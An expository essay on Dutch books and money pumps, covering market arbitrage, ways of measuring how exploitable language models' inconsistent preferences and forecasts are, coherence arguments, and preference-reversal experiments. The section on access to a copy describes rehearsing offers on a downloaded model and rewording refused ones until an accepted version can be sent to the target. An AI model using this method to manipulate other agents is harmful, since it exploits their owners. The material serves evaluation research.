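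The Dutch book against people who distrust their own future beliefs requires the same persistence from the adversary, because refusing the early bets helps these people only if it prevents the later bet.

Candidates can defend themselves even against a persistent adversary by choosing a plan at the start, such as accepting two swaps and refusing the third, and sticking to it even when they would prefer to deviate. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Rabinowicz argues that money pumps and Dutch books work only on agents who decide about each offer separately. Deciding about all the offers together is easy when they arrive at once, but it takes self-control when they arrive over months. It also requires a goal, and a candidate has no best outcome to plan for if they consider every contract in the circle unacceptable because another one beats it.

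### When adversaries compete

An adversary with no competitors can charge whatever its target will pay. But Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that competition prevents Dutch books against a large class of consumers whose preferences change over time.

Laibson gives the example of someone who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Their satisfaction from a day's food is its logarithm, and each day they give every later day half the weight of the current one. Today they weight tomorrow and the day after equally, so they want the same amount on both. Tomorrow they will want twice as much for that day as for the next, but they don't foresee this change.

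A single arbitrageur offers them 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units. By today's preferences this is just as good as what they have, so they accept. Tomorrow, the arbitrageur offers to replace the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 with 1.84 and 0.92, and they accept again.

| | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
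| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With one arbitrageur, the consumer ends up with less food on every day, about a third of a unit less in total. Several arbitrageurs would compete to offer better terms until they exchanged food between days one for one. The consumer would still change their mind, but would lose no food by trading back. They would also avoid losing food to a single arbitrageur if they foresaw their own change of taste.

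The theorem allows any beliefs about one's own future behaviour, however mistaken. It requires preferences to be time-separable, meaning that a person's satisfaction is a sum of separate amounts for each period. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives another condition under which consumers are safe. Neither result covers Gustafsson's candidate, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. Rival deans would presumably undercut each other's fees, but the candidate would have no reason to stop trading, so the market might never settle.

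Trading costs also weaken the protection. *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version by Yariv and Laibson (2004), finds that Dutch books become plausible when trades cost something, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. In the example, a fee of 0.01 units per trade would leave the consumer 0.02 units short even if every arbitrageur broke even.

A consumer can also trade themselves into a worse position without falling for a Dutch book. Suppose they start with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for three successive days. In a competitive market, they trade this for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and then for 3, 2 and 1. The total is unchanged, but they are worse off by their preferences on every day. On the first day they would have preferred the original amounts to the final ones, on the second they have less to look forward to, and on the third they have less to eat. Laibson shows that this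 can happen even to people who foresee their changing tastes, unless they can commit themselves to a plan.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the mark-ups that sellers charge confused buyers or the fees that hotel guests overlook. Competition protects consumers from losing money by trading in circles, but it doesn't ensure that they trade for good reasons or compare prices correctly.

### Arbitrage in prediction markets

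Prediction markets let people trade tickets that pay $1 if some event happens, so the ticket prices work like publicly posted probabilities. When the prices are incoherent, anyone can try to make a Dutch book against the market. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Oriol Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders had made about $40 million from such trades on the betting platform Polymarket.

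Almost all of this came from inconsistencies within a single market. Suppose tickets on the three candidates in an election cost 40, 30 and 25 cents, and one of the three must win. Buying all three costs 95 cents and returns $1. Traders can find this gap by adding up prices on one page, and a computer can check every market continuously. The main risk is that the third ticket's price rises after the trader has bought the first two.

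Inconsistencies between separate markets brought in well under 1 per cent of the total. One market might price a candidate's victory at 55 cents while another prices a victory for the candidate's party at 52 cents, even though the candidate can't win unless the party does. A trader could buy the party ticket for 52 cents and a ticket against the candidate for 45 cents, spending 97 cents to receive at least $1.

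This trade is harder for the adversary. It first has to notice the connection, which could be between any of the nearly half a million pairs that 1,000 questions form. It must also check that both markets will apply the same rules, because a dispute over who counts as the party's candidate could turn a sure profit into a loss. Then it may have to wait for the election. A gain of 3 cents on 97 is about 3.1 per cent, which is excellent for a month but less than a bank account paying 4 per cent would earn in a year.

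Adversaries may also overlook a profit because they don't expect to find one. *Unrealized arbitrage opportunities in naive equilibria with non-Bayesian belief processes* describes a market in which each trader assumes that the others update their beliefs correctly. If even one trader doesn't, prices change in ways that would allow a sure profit, but nobody takes it. That trader could still be exploited if somebody checked for such a profit.

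## Measuring how predictable an AI system's inconsistencies are

An AI system's inconsistencies, unlike a prediction market's prices, are visible only when somebody asks the right questions. An evaluator can easily give a language model the same choice a thousand times, starting a new conversation each time, and count the answers. An adversary's ability to exploit these inconsistencies depends on how often someone who has studied the earlier answers could guess the next one. If the model contradicts itself in the same way every time, that person could always guess correctly.

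### Asking again

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation.
2. Ask logically related questions, such as the remaining comparison in a possible cycle, or the chance that an event won't happen.
3. Reword the questions, swap the order of the options and change their labels.
4. List the inconsistencies, then repeat the questions that produced them and see which ones recur.

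*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows much of this procedure for preferences between films. It gives a model the same pair of films ten times, compares the rankings from five separate runs, tries several wordings, and compares the number of cycles with the number that coin tosses or a single noisy ranking would produce.

The last step guards against mistaking random choices for cyclic preferences. If a model chooses by coin toss and a judge tests it on 10,000 groups of three options, asking about each pair 20 times, about four groups will show a cycle in which every preference wins at least 14 of its 20 trials. A fresh sample is very unlikely to show any of these cycles as strongly again.

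Suppose one model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in 70 of 100 trials each, while another shows each of these preferences in 50 of 100. The last row of the table assumes that a $1 fee for swapping doesn't change these frequencies.

| | 70 in each | 50 in each |
|---|---|---|
| Could coin tossing explain it? | about a 1 in 25,000 chance for each pair | yes |
| Could one ranking with random slips explain it? | no | yes, if the options are equally good |
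| Could a mixture of rankings explain it? | possibly | yes |
| Chance that 100 new trials per pair show this cycle | nearly 100% | about 10% |
| Average income per offer, swapping in this direction | $0.70 | $0.50 |

A single ranking with random slips can't make the majority choices form a circle, because the higher-ranked option would still win most of the trials in each pair. A mixture of rankings is harder to rule out. The three frequencies add up to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2 for such mixtures, but with 100 trials per pair the sum has a standard error of about 0.08. The judge would need about 250 trials per pair before an excess of 0.1 equaled two standard errors.

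An adversary earns 70 cents per offer if it offers the 70 per cent model swaps in the right direction, and 30 cents if it offers them in the wrong one. If it picks a direction by tossing a coin, it earns 50 cents on average, so studying the model is worth 20 cents per offer. If the 50 per cent model really does choose at random, the adversary gains nothing by studying it, but still earns an average of 50 cents per offer.

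### Order, labels and language

If the judge lists A first in half of 100 trials, a model that always picks the first option will choose A 50 times. A count of 50 therefore doesn't prove that a model chooses at random.

| Model's habit | Chooses A when A comes first | Chooses A when B comes first | Total for A | Answers an adversary can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
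| always picks the first option | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 100% |
| leans towards A | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| leans towards A and the first option | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 of 100 | 80% |

An adversary that writes its own offers can put the option it wants the model to choose at the top. The judge should therefore measure how predictable the model is under each condition an adversary could control before averaging any results.

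Such habits are common. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models are coherent about the economic content of their choices, yet they often treat identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions change. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money models would accept as compensation for an inconvenience. Switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, sometimes by up to two orders of magnitude. A judge who asked only in English would not find this effect, however many times they repeated the question.

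### Turning forecasts into a guaranteed profit

Probabilities are easier to check than preferences because they must fit together according to the rules of logic. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) expresses each inconsistency as a sum of money. It treats a model's forecasts as the opening prices of an automated market maker, a program that accepts every trade and adjusts its price as it does so. A trader who moves the price of a $1 ticket from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee by choosing the new prices.

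Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a party will win an election and 0.6 that it won't. The trader's best plan is to lower both prices by about five cents, so that they add up to a dollar.

| | Party wins | Party doesn't win |
|---|---|---|
| Moving "wins" from 50 to 45 cents | −10.6 cents | +9.6 cents |
| Moving "doesn't win" from 60 to 55 cents | +11.7 cents | −8.6 cents |
| Total | about +1 cent | about +1 cent |

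Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if the guaranteed profit is at least this large. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 yield a hundredth of a cent, so small inconsistencies hardly count. An error of a given size counts for more near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but yield 5.7 cents.

They tested eight models on ten kinds of check, using questions from prediction markets and questions based on news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model released in 2024, failed often:

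| Check | What should hold | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | a reworded question gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | chance of P, times chance of Q given P, equals chance of both | 41% | 66% |

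A single round of checks doesn't reveal whether the failures are systematic. If each forecast varied at random around a coherent average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a pair like the one in the example would miss a total of 100 per cent by ten points or more about 16 per cent of the time. O1-mini failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, which suggests that many of its failures came from unstable answers rather than a specific confusion about opposites. Asking each question 30 times and averaging the answers would settle this. The standard deviation of the total would then be only about 1.3 points, so a lasting gap of ten points would be obvious.

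The difference matters less to a trader who can see the prices before betting, because that trader, like Peter's friend, can profit from random errors too.

Models with lower inconsistency scores tended to forecast more accurately. Across the models, the correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. However, some individual checks were poor predictors of accuracy. On the news questions, models with worse negation scores were slightly more accurate.

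More recent forecasts allow smaller guaranteed profits. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, 14 questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions and calculated the best Dutch book against its answers. The guaranteed profit averaged $2.07 per $1,000 staked. It reached at least $1 in 48 cases and at least $10 in six. Rounding could account for no more than five cents, so the inconsistency is real, but a trading fee of 0.25% would exceed the average profit.

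### How coherent are language models' preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average value and a random spread around it. This statistical model fitted the choices of larger language models better. In the largest ones, the chance that three randomly selected outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were made by coin toss.

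At a rate of 1 per cent, an adversary would need about 300 questions to find a cycle. Many of the cycles it found would probably involve outcomes the model values almost equally, and those cycles might not recur.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test on seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices, but the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described later actions much better than stated preferences did. A judge who is worried about trades should therefore test the model by having it make them.

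Other tests find less order. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged long answers to questions, and their judgements formed cycles in 4.7 per cent of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether the prices that models attach to items are consistent. Suppose a model values one mug at $12 and another at $9, but says it would pay $5 to exchange the cheaper mug for the more expensive one. If it trades at these prices, it can pay $5 for the exchange, sell the more expensive mug for $12 and buy back the cheaper one for $9, which leaves it with its original mug and $2 less. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single set of values could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

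Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as noise around one set of values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests that assumption on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models chose between every pair of 50 items, with each pair presented in four wordings and both orders. If a model prefers X to Y and Y to Z at least half the time, ordinary noise around one ranking implies that it should prefer X to Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule by more than chance allows, even within a single wording and order.

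The rule assumes that the noise is the same for every item. Suppose an AI model values X well above Y, and Y slightly above Z, but its valuation of Z varies widely. It might choose X over Y 99 per cent of the time and X over Z only 60 per cent. These choices break the rule even though the model has a single ranking. The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues use allows for this uneven noise. But Chawla and colleagues also found cycles in the majority choices, which uneven noise can't explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

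Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. In the car dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on artificial data. If they are right, a judge should also check whether a model sticks to one ranking throughout a conversation. If it does, an adversary can use the first few answers to work out which ranking is active. The adversary couldn't lead the model through a cycle of trades in that conversation, but it might do so by trading with several copies that share an account.

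*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found even less evidence of stable rankings. Five models chose the worse of two moral violations, using six groups of examples in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
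| Some mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

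This is a reason for caution about pooled results like those of Mazeika and colleagues, but it doesn't refute them. Wasson and colleagues averaged over different examples as well as different orders, while Mazeika and colleagues pooled answers about the same two outcomes. The models in the moral test also had to answer without reasoning first. An adversary makes each offer in a particular order and with particular words, so the unpooled answers are the useful ones to it.

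### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about mistakes. When a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They ran each task at least 30 times and used the formula

error = bias² + variance,

where bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

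Their measure for programming tasks scores a run 1 if the model's code fails a test and 0 if it passes. If the code fails in a share w of runs, the total error is w, of which w² is systematic and w(1 − w) is random. The figures below are new calculations for a single test.

| Runs that fail | Systematic part | Random part | Random share of error | Success rate of the best guess about the next run |
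|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 90% |

A model that fails one run in ten has a random share of 90 per cent, although an observer who always predicts success will be right 90 per cent of the time. The random share therefore doesn't measure how well an adversary could predict the model.

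Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, on repairs to real software, and on questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The random share rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had a clearly higher random share but nearly the same accuracy.

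Model size had a less uniform effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, had a smaller share of errors that were random. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and five million parameters, to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. These models' systematic error shrank faster with size than their random error did.

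Critics have challenged both the definition and the conclusions. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them random, would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. He also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. In one set of tests on Google's Gemma 3 models, the random share of error fell as size increased for four of five groups of questions. In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result on long tasks their most robust finding.

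*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* disputes what that finding reveals about models. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever model produces it, so the result would reflect the questions. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about the nature of AI, but an adversary would face the same variable answers whatever caused them. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the random share combines failures with different causes and remedies, and this objection matters more to a judge.

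Random error in this sense differs from a cyclic preference. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in all 100 trials has no variance, so an adversary can exploit it with complete confidence. Conversely, one commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the measure would count game players as incoherent for randomising even when that is the best strategy.

A model can become easier to exploit as its choices become more consistent from one occasion to the next. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers divides the variance by about E without affecting the bias. Suppose the model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 70 per cent of the time each does something similar, answering each question 21 times in private and acting on the majority. It will then make each of those choices about 97 per cent of the time, and the adversary's income will rise from 70 to 97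 cents per offer.

### What access to a copy adds

An adversary that questions the target directly may have to pay for each answer, and the target may notice. It can question a downloaded copy of the same model as often as it likes without the model's owner finding out. If a cycle occurs in one group in a million and checking each group takes three answers, reducing the cost of an answer from ten cents to a hundredth of a cent lowers the average cost of finding a cycle from $300,000 to $300.

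An adversary with a copy of the model may not need to count answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and anyone running the model can read these probabilities. Wasson and colleagues obtained their choice probabilities this way, without repeating any question. For the model at 70 per cent in each pair, three such readings would show that the total is 2.1, whereas counting answers takes hundreds of trials. But the readings describe only an immediate answer. A model that reasons before it chooses may choose differently, so the adversary has to let it finish reasoning and count its answers.

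Many systems also have a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely word, so it should give the same answer to exactly the same text. (*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* requires only 95 per cent agreement at this setting, which allows for some variation.) Setting the temperature to zero therefore turns noisy incoherence into hidden incoherence. The adversary can try an offer on its copy, reword it if the copy refuses, and send the target only a version that the copy accepted. If half of all wordings succeed, the adversary needs two attempts on average.

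Rehearsing an attack on a copy of the system works less well if the target has private instructions or a long memory, because the copy then receives different text. A judge can measure this protection by giving copies a range of plausible instructions and seeing how often their answers agree. If an inconsistency appears under nearly all of these instructions, keeping the real ones secret won't help much.

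### Testing against a live adversary

Direct tests, in which one AI system trades or bargains to profit from another's inconsistencies, seem to be rare. The Dutch books against language models described above are calculations, and nobody placed the bets. According to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar also computed Dutch books against language models only as a measurement. For future training, Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversarial system invent the checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail. The rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies contests come closer to a direct test, but they test predictable habits in a game rather than conflicting preferences.

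A useful experiment would have two adversaries offer the target the same goods, with known market prices, but let only one study a copy of the target beforehand. The profit of the adversary without a copy would measure what the target loses through noise and obvious mistakes, and the difference between the two profits would measure how much more it loses by being predictable. Against the model with a 70 per cent preference in each pair, the adversary with a copy should earn about 70 cents per offer, and the other about 50 cents until it learns the direction of the cycle. Both should earn 50 cents against the model that tosses coins.

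## Checking what losses remove: known defects or incoherence in general

A language model that loses 70 cents per offer may not go on losing it, because its owner may notice and retrain it. It is tempting to conclude that adversaries clean up only part of an agent's incoherence. They punish the defects they can predict, somebody repairs those, and the unpredictable ones remain. This conclusion relies on three assumptions:

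- Adversaries profit only from defects they can predict.
- Repairs happen only because of losses to adversaries.
- A repair fixes only the defect that caused the loss.

The red mug case rules out the assumption about profit, except for adversaries that must commit to a trade before seeing what the agent will do. Whether the assumptions about repairs hold depends more on the agent and its makers than on the adversary.

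### What people can predict, an optimised agent can remove

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that highly optimised agents will look coherent to people. Optimisation here means any process that keeps changing an agent to get better results, such as training, engineering or the agent's own efforts to improve. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* sets out the argument using the example of a traveller who pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley. The traveller has spent $150 to end up where they started.

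Seeing that something has gone wrong doesn't require a theory of rationality. The traveller may notice the missing money, and if the traveller is an AI system, its programmers may notice too. A training process that rewards results would give the round trip a low score. Yudkowsky concludes that people won't be able to name, in advance, any specific large inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised agent. If people can identify an inconsistency with little effort, so can the agent, and if it is large enough to matter, it is worth removing.

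The argument also covers inconsistencies that are harder to see than a cycle. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet most would rather have a 9 per cent chance of $5 million than a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Arbital turns this pattern, known as the Allais paradox, into a money pump. A game pays nothing unless a ten-sided die comes up 9. If it does, the player gets $1 million if a switch is at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the roll, a player with these preferences pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. If the die comes up 9, they pay another cent to move it back. Anyone who has read about the paradox can offer this game to a stranger.

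Yudkowsky's conclusion is about what people can predict, so it may not hold for a more capable observer. Arbital gives the example of an agent that becomes more confident in a theorem when somebody mentions a lemma that helps to prove it. Suppose the agent puts a value of 40 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. Somebody then asks about a ticket that pays $1 only if the theorem and the lemma are both true. Thinking about the lemma shows the agent how the proof might go, so it values this second ticket at 60 cents, although it can't be worth more than the first. An adversary that knew which lemma to mention could buy the first ticket for 40 cents, sell the second for 60, and keep at least 20 cents whether or not the theorem and the lemma are true.

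The agent can't think through every lemma in advance, because that would take too much computation. If it missed one, it would look coherent to someone who didn't know that lemma, but a better mathematician would see how to exploit it. The thesis therefore offers little reassurance about an adversary with more knowledge or computing power than the agent.

It also doesn't imply that random errors will survive. The mug's owner will lose about 50 cents per offer on average, even though nobody can predict whether the owner will accept the next one. A simple rule against paying to swap goods of equal value would end the loss, so Yudkowsky's argument suggests that optimisation would remove this kind of noise too.

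Arbital lists several exceptions. An inconsistency that never leaves the agent worse off isn't worth even a small amount of computing power to remove. For example, someone who would swap three mugs in a circle for free, but would never pay for a swap, might keep that habit forever. A training process may also produce a very capable agent but fail to remove a particular kind of defect, such as one that appears only in situations absent from training. That defect would persist only if the agent also overlooked or tolerated it, since otherwise the agent would remove it. Finally, someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware while preventing the system from modifying itself.

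### Repairs without an adversary

Much of the pressure towards coherence comes from sources other than adversaries. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways incoherence can lead to change: the agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may redesign it, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. None of these requires anyone to know where the inconsistency is before it causes a loss.

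Grace illustrates shifting incoherence with a company that goes through three chief executives in turn, each with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. It wastes money on projects it starts and abandons, even if no rival could have predicted who would be in charge or what they would want. An investor who looked only at the accounts would have a reason to demand a change.

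In another of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less access than it could have had for $5. The user can see that the bill is too high without understanding how the assistant's preferences conflict.

These pressures may still change nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. The prospect of loss may not motivate an agent that approves of each trade in a money pump, since it could conclude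 that losing the money was fine.

An agent with noisy incoherence pays for pointless swaps at random, and this steady loss will show up in its accounts. A hidden cycle costs nothing until somebody offers the right trades in the right order, so until then neither the agent nor its owner has anything to notice. The defects most likely to survive are therefore those that haven't yet caused a loss, which aren't necessarily the unpredictable ones.

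Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She points out that people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though an engineer might fix an AI system much faster.

### Whether the thesis is empty

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has objected that coherence rules out no behaviour. In the standard theory, an agent is coherent if it acts as though it gives every outcome a number and chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average. Grace illustrates the objection with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature is coherent if it gives a 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and a 0 to everything else. The taxi passenger may also simply like riding in circles. People often pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home without being tricked by the airline.

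Grace replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a flattering way to describe it. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to drive off once the argument is over. Likewise, if the twitching creature has conflicting urges and the means to resolve them, its behaviour will probably change. Coherence can matter by making some behaviour less likely, even if it makes none impossible.

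This reply requires preferences that exist separately from behaviour, and Grace concedes that it isn't entirely clear what would count as such a preference. Another reply avoids this problem by ignoring differences between outcomes when nobody who builds or trains agents cares about those differences. No ordinary training process rewards one exact series of twitches over another, but many would penalise an agent for spending $150 to end up where it started. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between being coherent and pursuing goals.

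Shah's objection is logically correct, and it means that the mathematics of coherence can't predict behaviour on its own. It matters less to someone who entrusts an agent with money, because owners repair whatever costs them money, whether or not it is incoherent. If the agent really does enjoy taxi rides, it has lost nothing by its own standards, but its owner has still lost $150. Grace describes an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and then discovers that their AI has paid $15 for one because it was Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner still has reason to change it.

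### Putting people through a money pump

Psychologists and economists have tested whether losses make people more consistent. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews experiments that offer people pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

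Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported this pattern, called preference reversal, in 1971. In their experiment with real payoffs, 32.1 per cent of decisions showed it, while 4.8 per cent showed the opposite inconsistency. An adversary can therefore guess which of the two inconsistencies a stranger will show.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, exploited this. Their subjects twice went through six pairs of bets, pricing each bet and choosing one from each pair. In one group, after the first run and before the second, the experimenter money-pumped everyone who had reversed. If a subject had chosen the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the experimenter sold them the long shot for $5, swapped it for the safe bet and then bought the safe bet for $3. The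 subject lost $2 of a $7 stake.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, pumped group | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per person, other group | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, pumped group | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, other group | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Multiplying the number of reversals by the price gap roughly estimates what an adversary could take from each person in one round of pumping. In the pumped group, it fell from about $7.90 to $2.80, a drop of 64 per cent. In the other group, it fell from about $9 to $5.70, or 37 per cent. The pump seems to have helped, but practice alone also made people harder to exploit. The two groups made about the same number of reversals in the second run, so part of the pumped group's improvement may reflect an unusually bad start.

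Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, used a harsher design. Each of 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, and the experimenter repeatedly took money from anyone who reversed until their prices matched their choice. On the first pair, 29 subjects reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. The next two pairs tested how well the lesson lasted.

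| | Reversed on the second pair | Reversed on the third pair |
|---|---|---|
| People the experimenter had already pumped | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| People the experimenter had not yet pumped | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair, people who had been through the pump reversed much less often than those who hadn't, even though everyone in the first group had already shown a tendency to reverse. The numbers are small, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Braga adds that the subjects never played the bets, so they had no reason to care which bet was better and needed only to learn to give matching answers.

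### Whether the lesson carries over

People who learn to avoid one pump might become more coherent in general or might learn only about that pump. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether discipline in a market-like setting would affect choices outside it. People who stopped reversing their preferences in the market-like setting also stopped in a second setting, even though the choices there were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

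This is good evidence that a repair can extend beyond the trades that caused the losses. But people seem to have learned something narrower than coherence, because they mainly lowered the prices they put on long shots. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Cherry and Shogren also found a similar effect from hypothetical examples of money pumps, without any real losses, and that people who had learned about the pump tended to put lower values even on long shots that weren't part of any pair.

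A rule such as "don't overpay for long shots" would explain all of these results. It would remove preference reversals whether the prize is money or a bear, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a cycle among holiday destinations or jobs. None of these experiments tested an unrelated kind of inconsistency, so they don't show how far the lesson extends.

### What ordinary markets correct

Loomes and colleagues doubt that money-pump experiments show much about everyday life, where people rarely meet a money pump outside a confidence trick. They consider a more modest pressure, under which people correct only the errors that a market has made costly.

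Suppose someone values a bet at £3 but bids £5 for it in an auction. If the price is £4, they overpay by £1 and have a reason to bid less next time. If they had bid £3.50, they would still have bid too much, but they wouldn't have bought the bet or learned anything. If they bid £5 and pay only £2, they gain £1 despite the error. After enough rounds, nobody makes costly mistakes, although many bids may still be wrong.

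Loomes and colleagues put 175 students in groups of five or seven and had them bid to buy, and offer to sell, a safe bet and a long shot. Each auction ran six times, and the students then chose between the two bets. At first the students demanded much more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round this gap had shrunk, and the market prices in buying and selling auctions no longer differed significantly. But the gaps still varied from person to person almost as much as before, which the researchers suggest may reflect random variation that markets don't correct.

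Preference reversals also persisted. The students' selling prices were inconsistent with their choices 59 times in the first round and 61 times in the last, and their buying prices were inconsistent 49 and 53 times. The auctions never penalised anyone for choosing one bet and pricing the other higher, because no trader combined the two decisions. This supports the view that losses remove the defects that cause them but not related defects.

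An earlier experiment by James Cox and David Grether, which Braga also reviews, found a larger improvement. In one type of auction with real payoffs, people chose the safe bet 36 times, and 27 of these choices conflicted with the first prices they had given. After five rounds of pricing, only ten conflicted with the latest prices. But of the 24 choices of the long shot, the number in conflict rose from two to eight. The inconsistencies no longer leaned predictably in one direction, but 18 of the 60 choices were still inconsistent with the prices.

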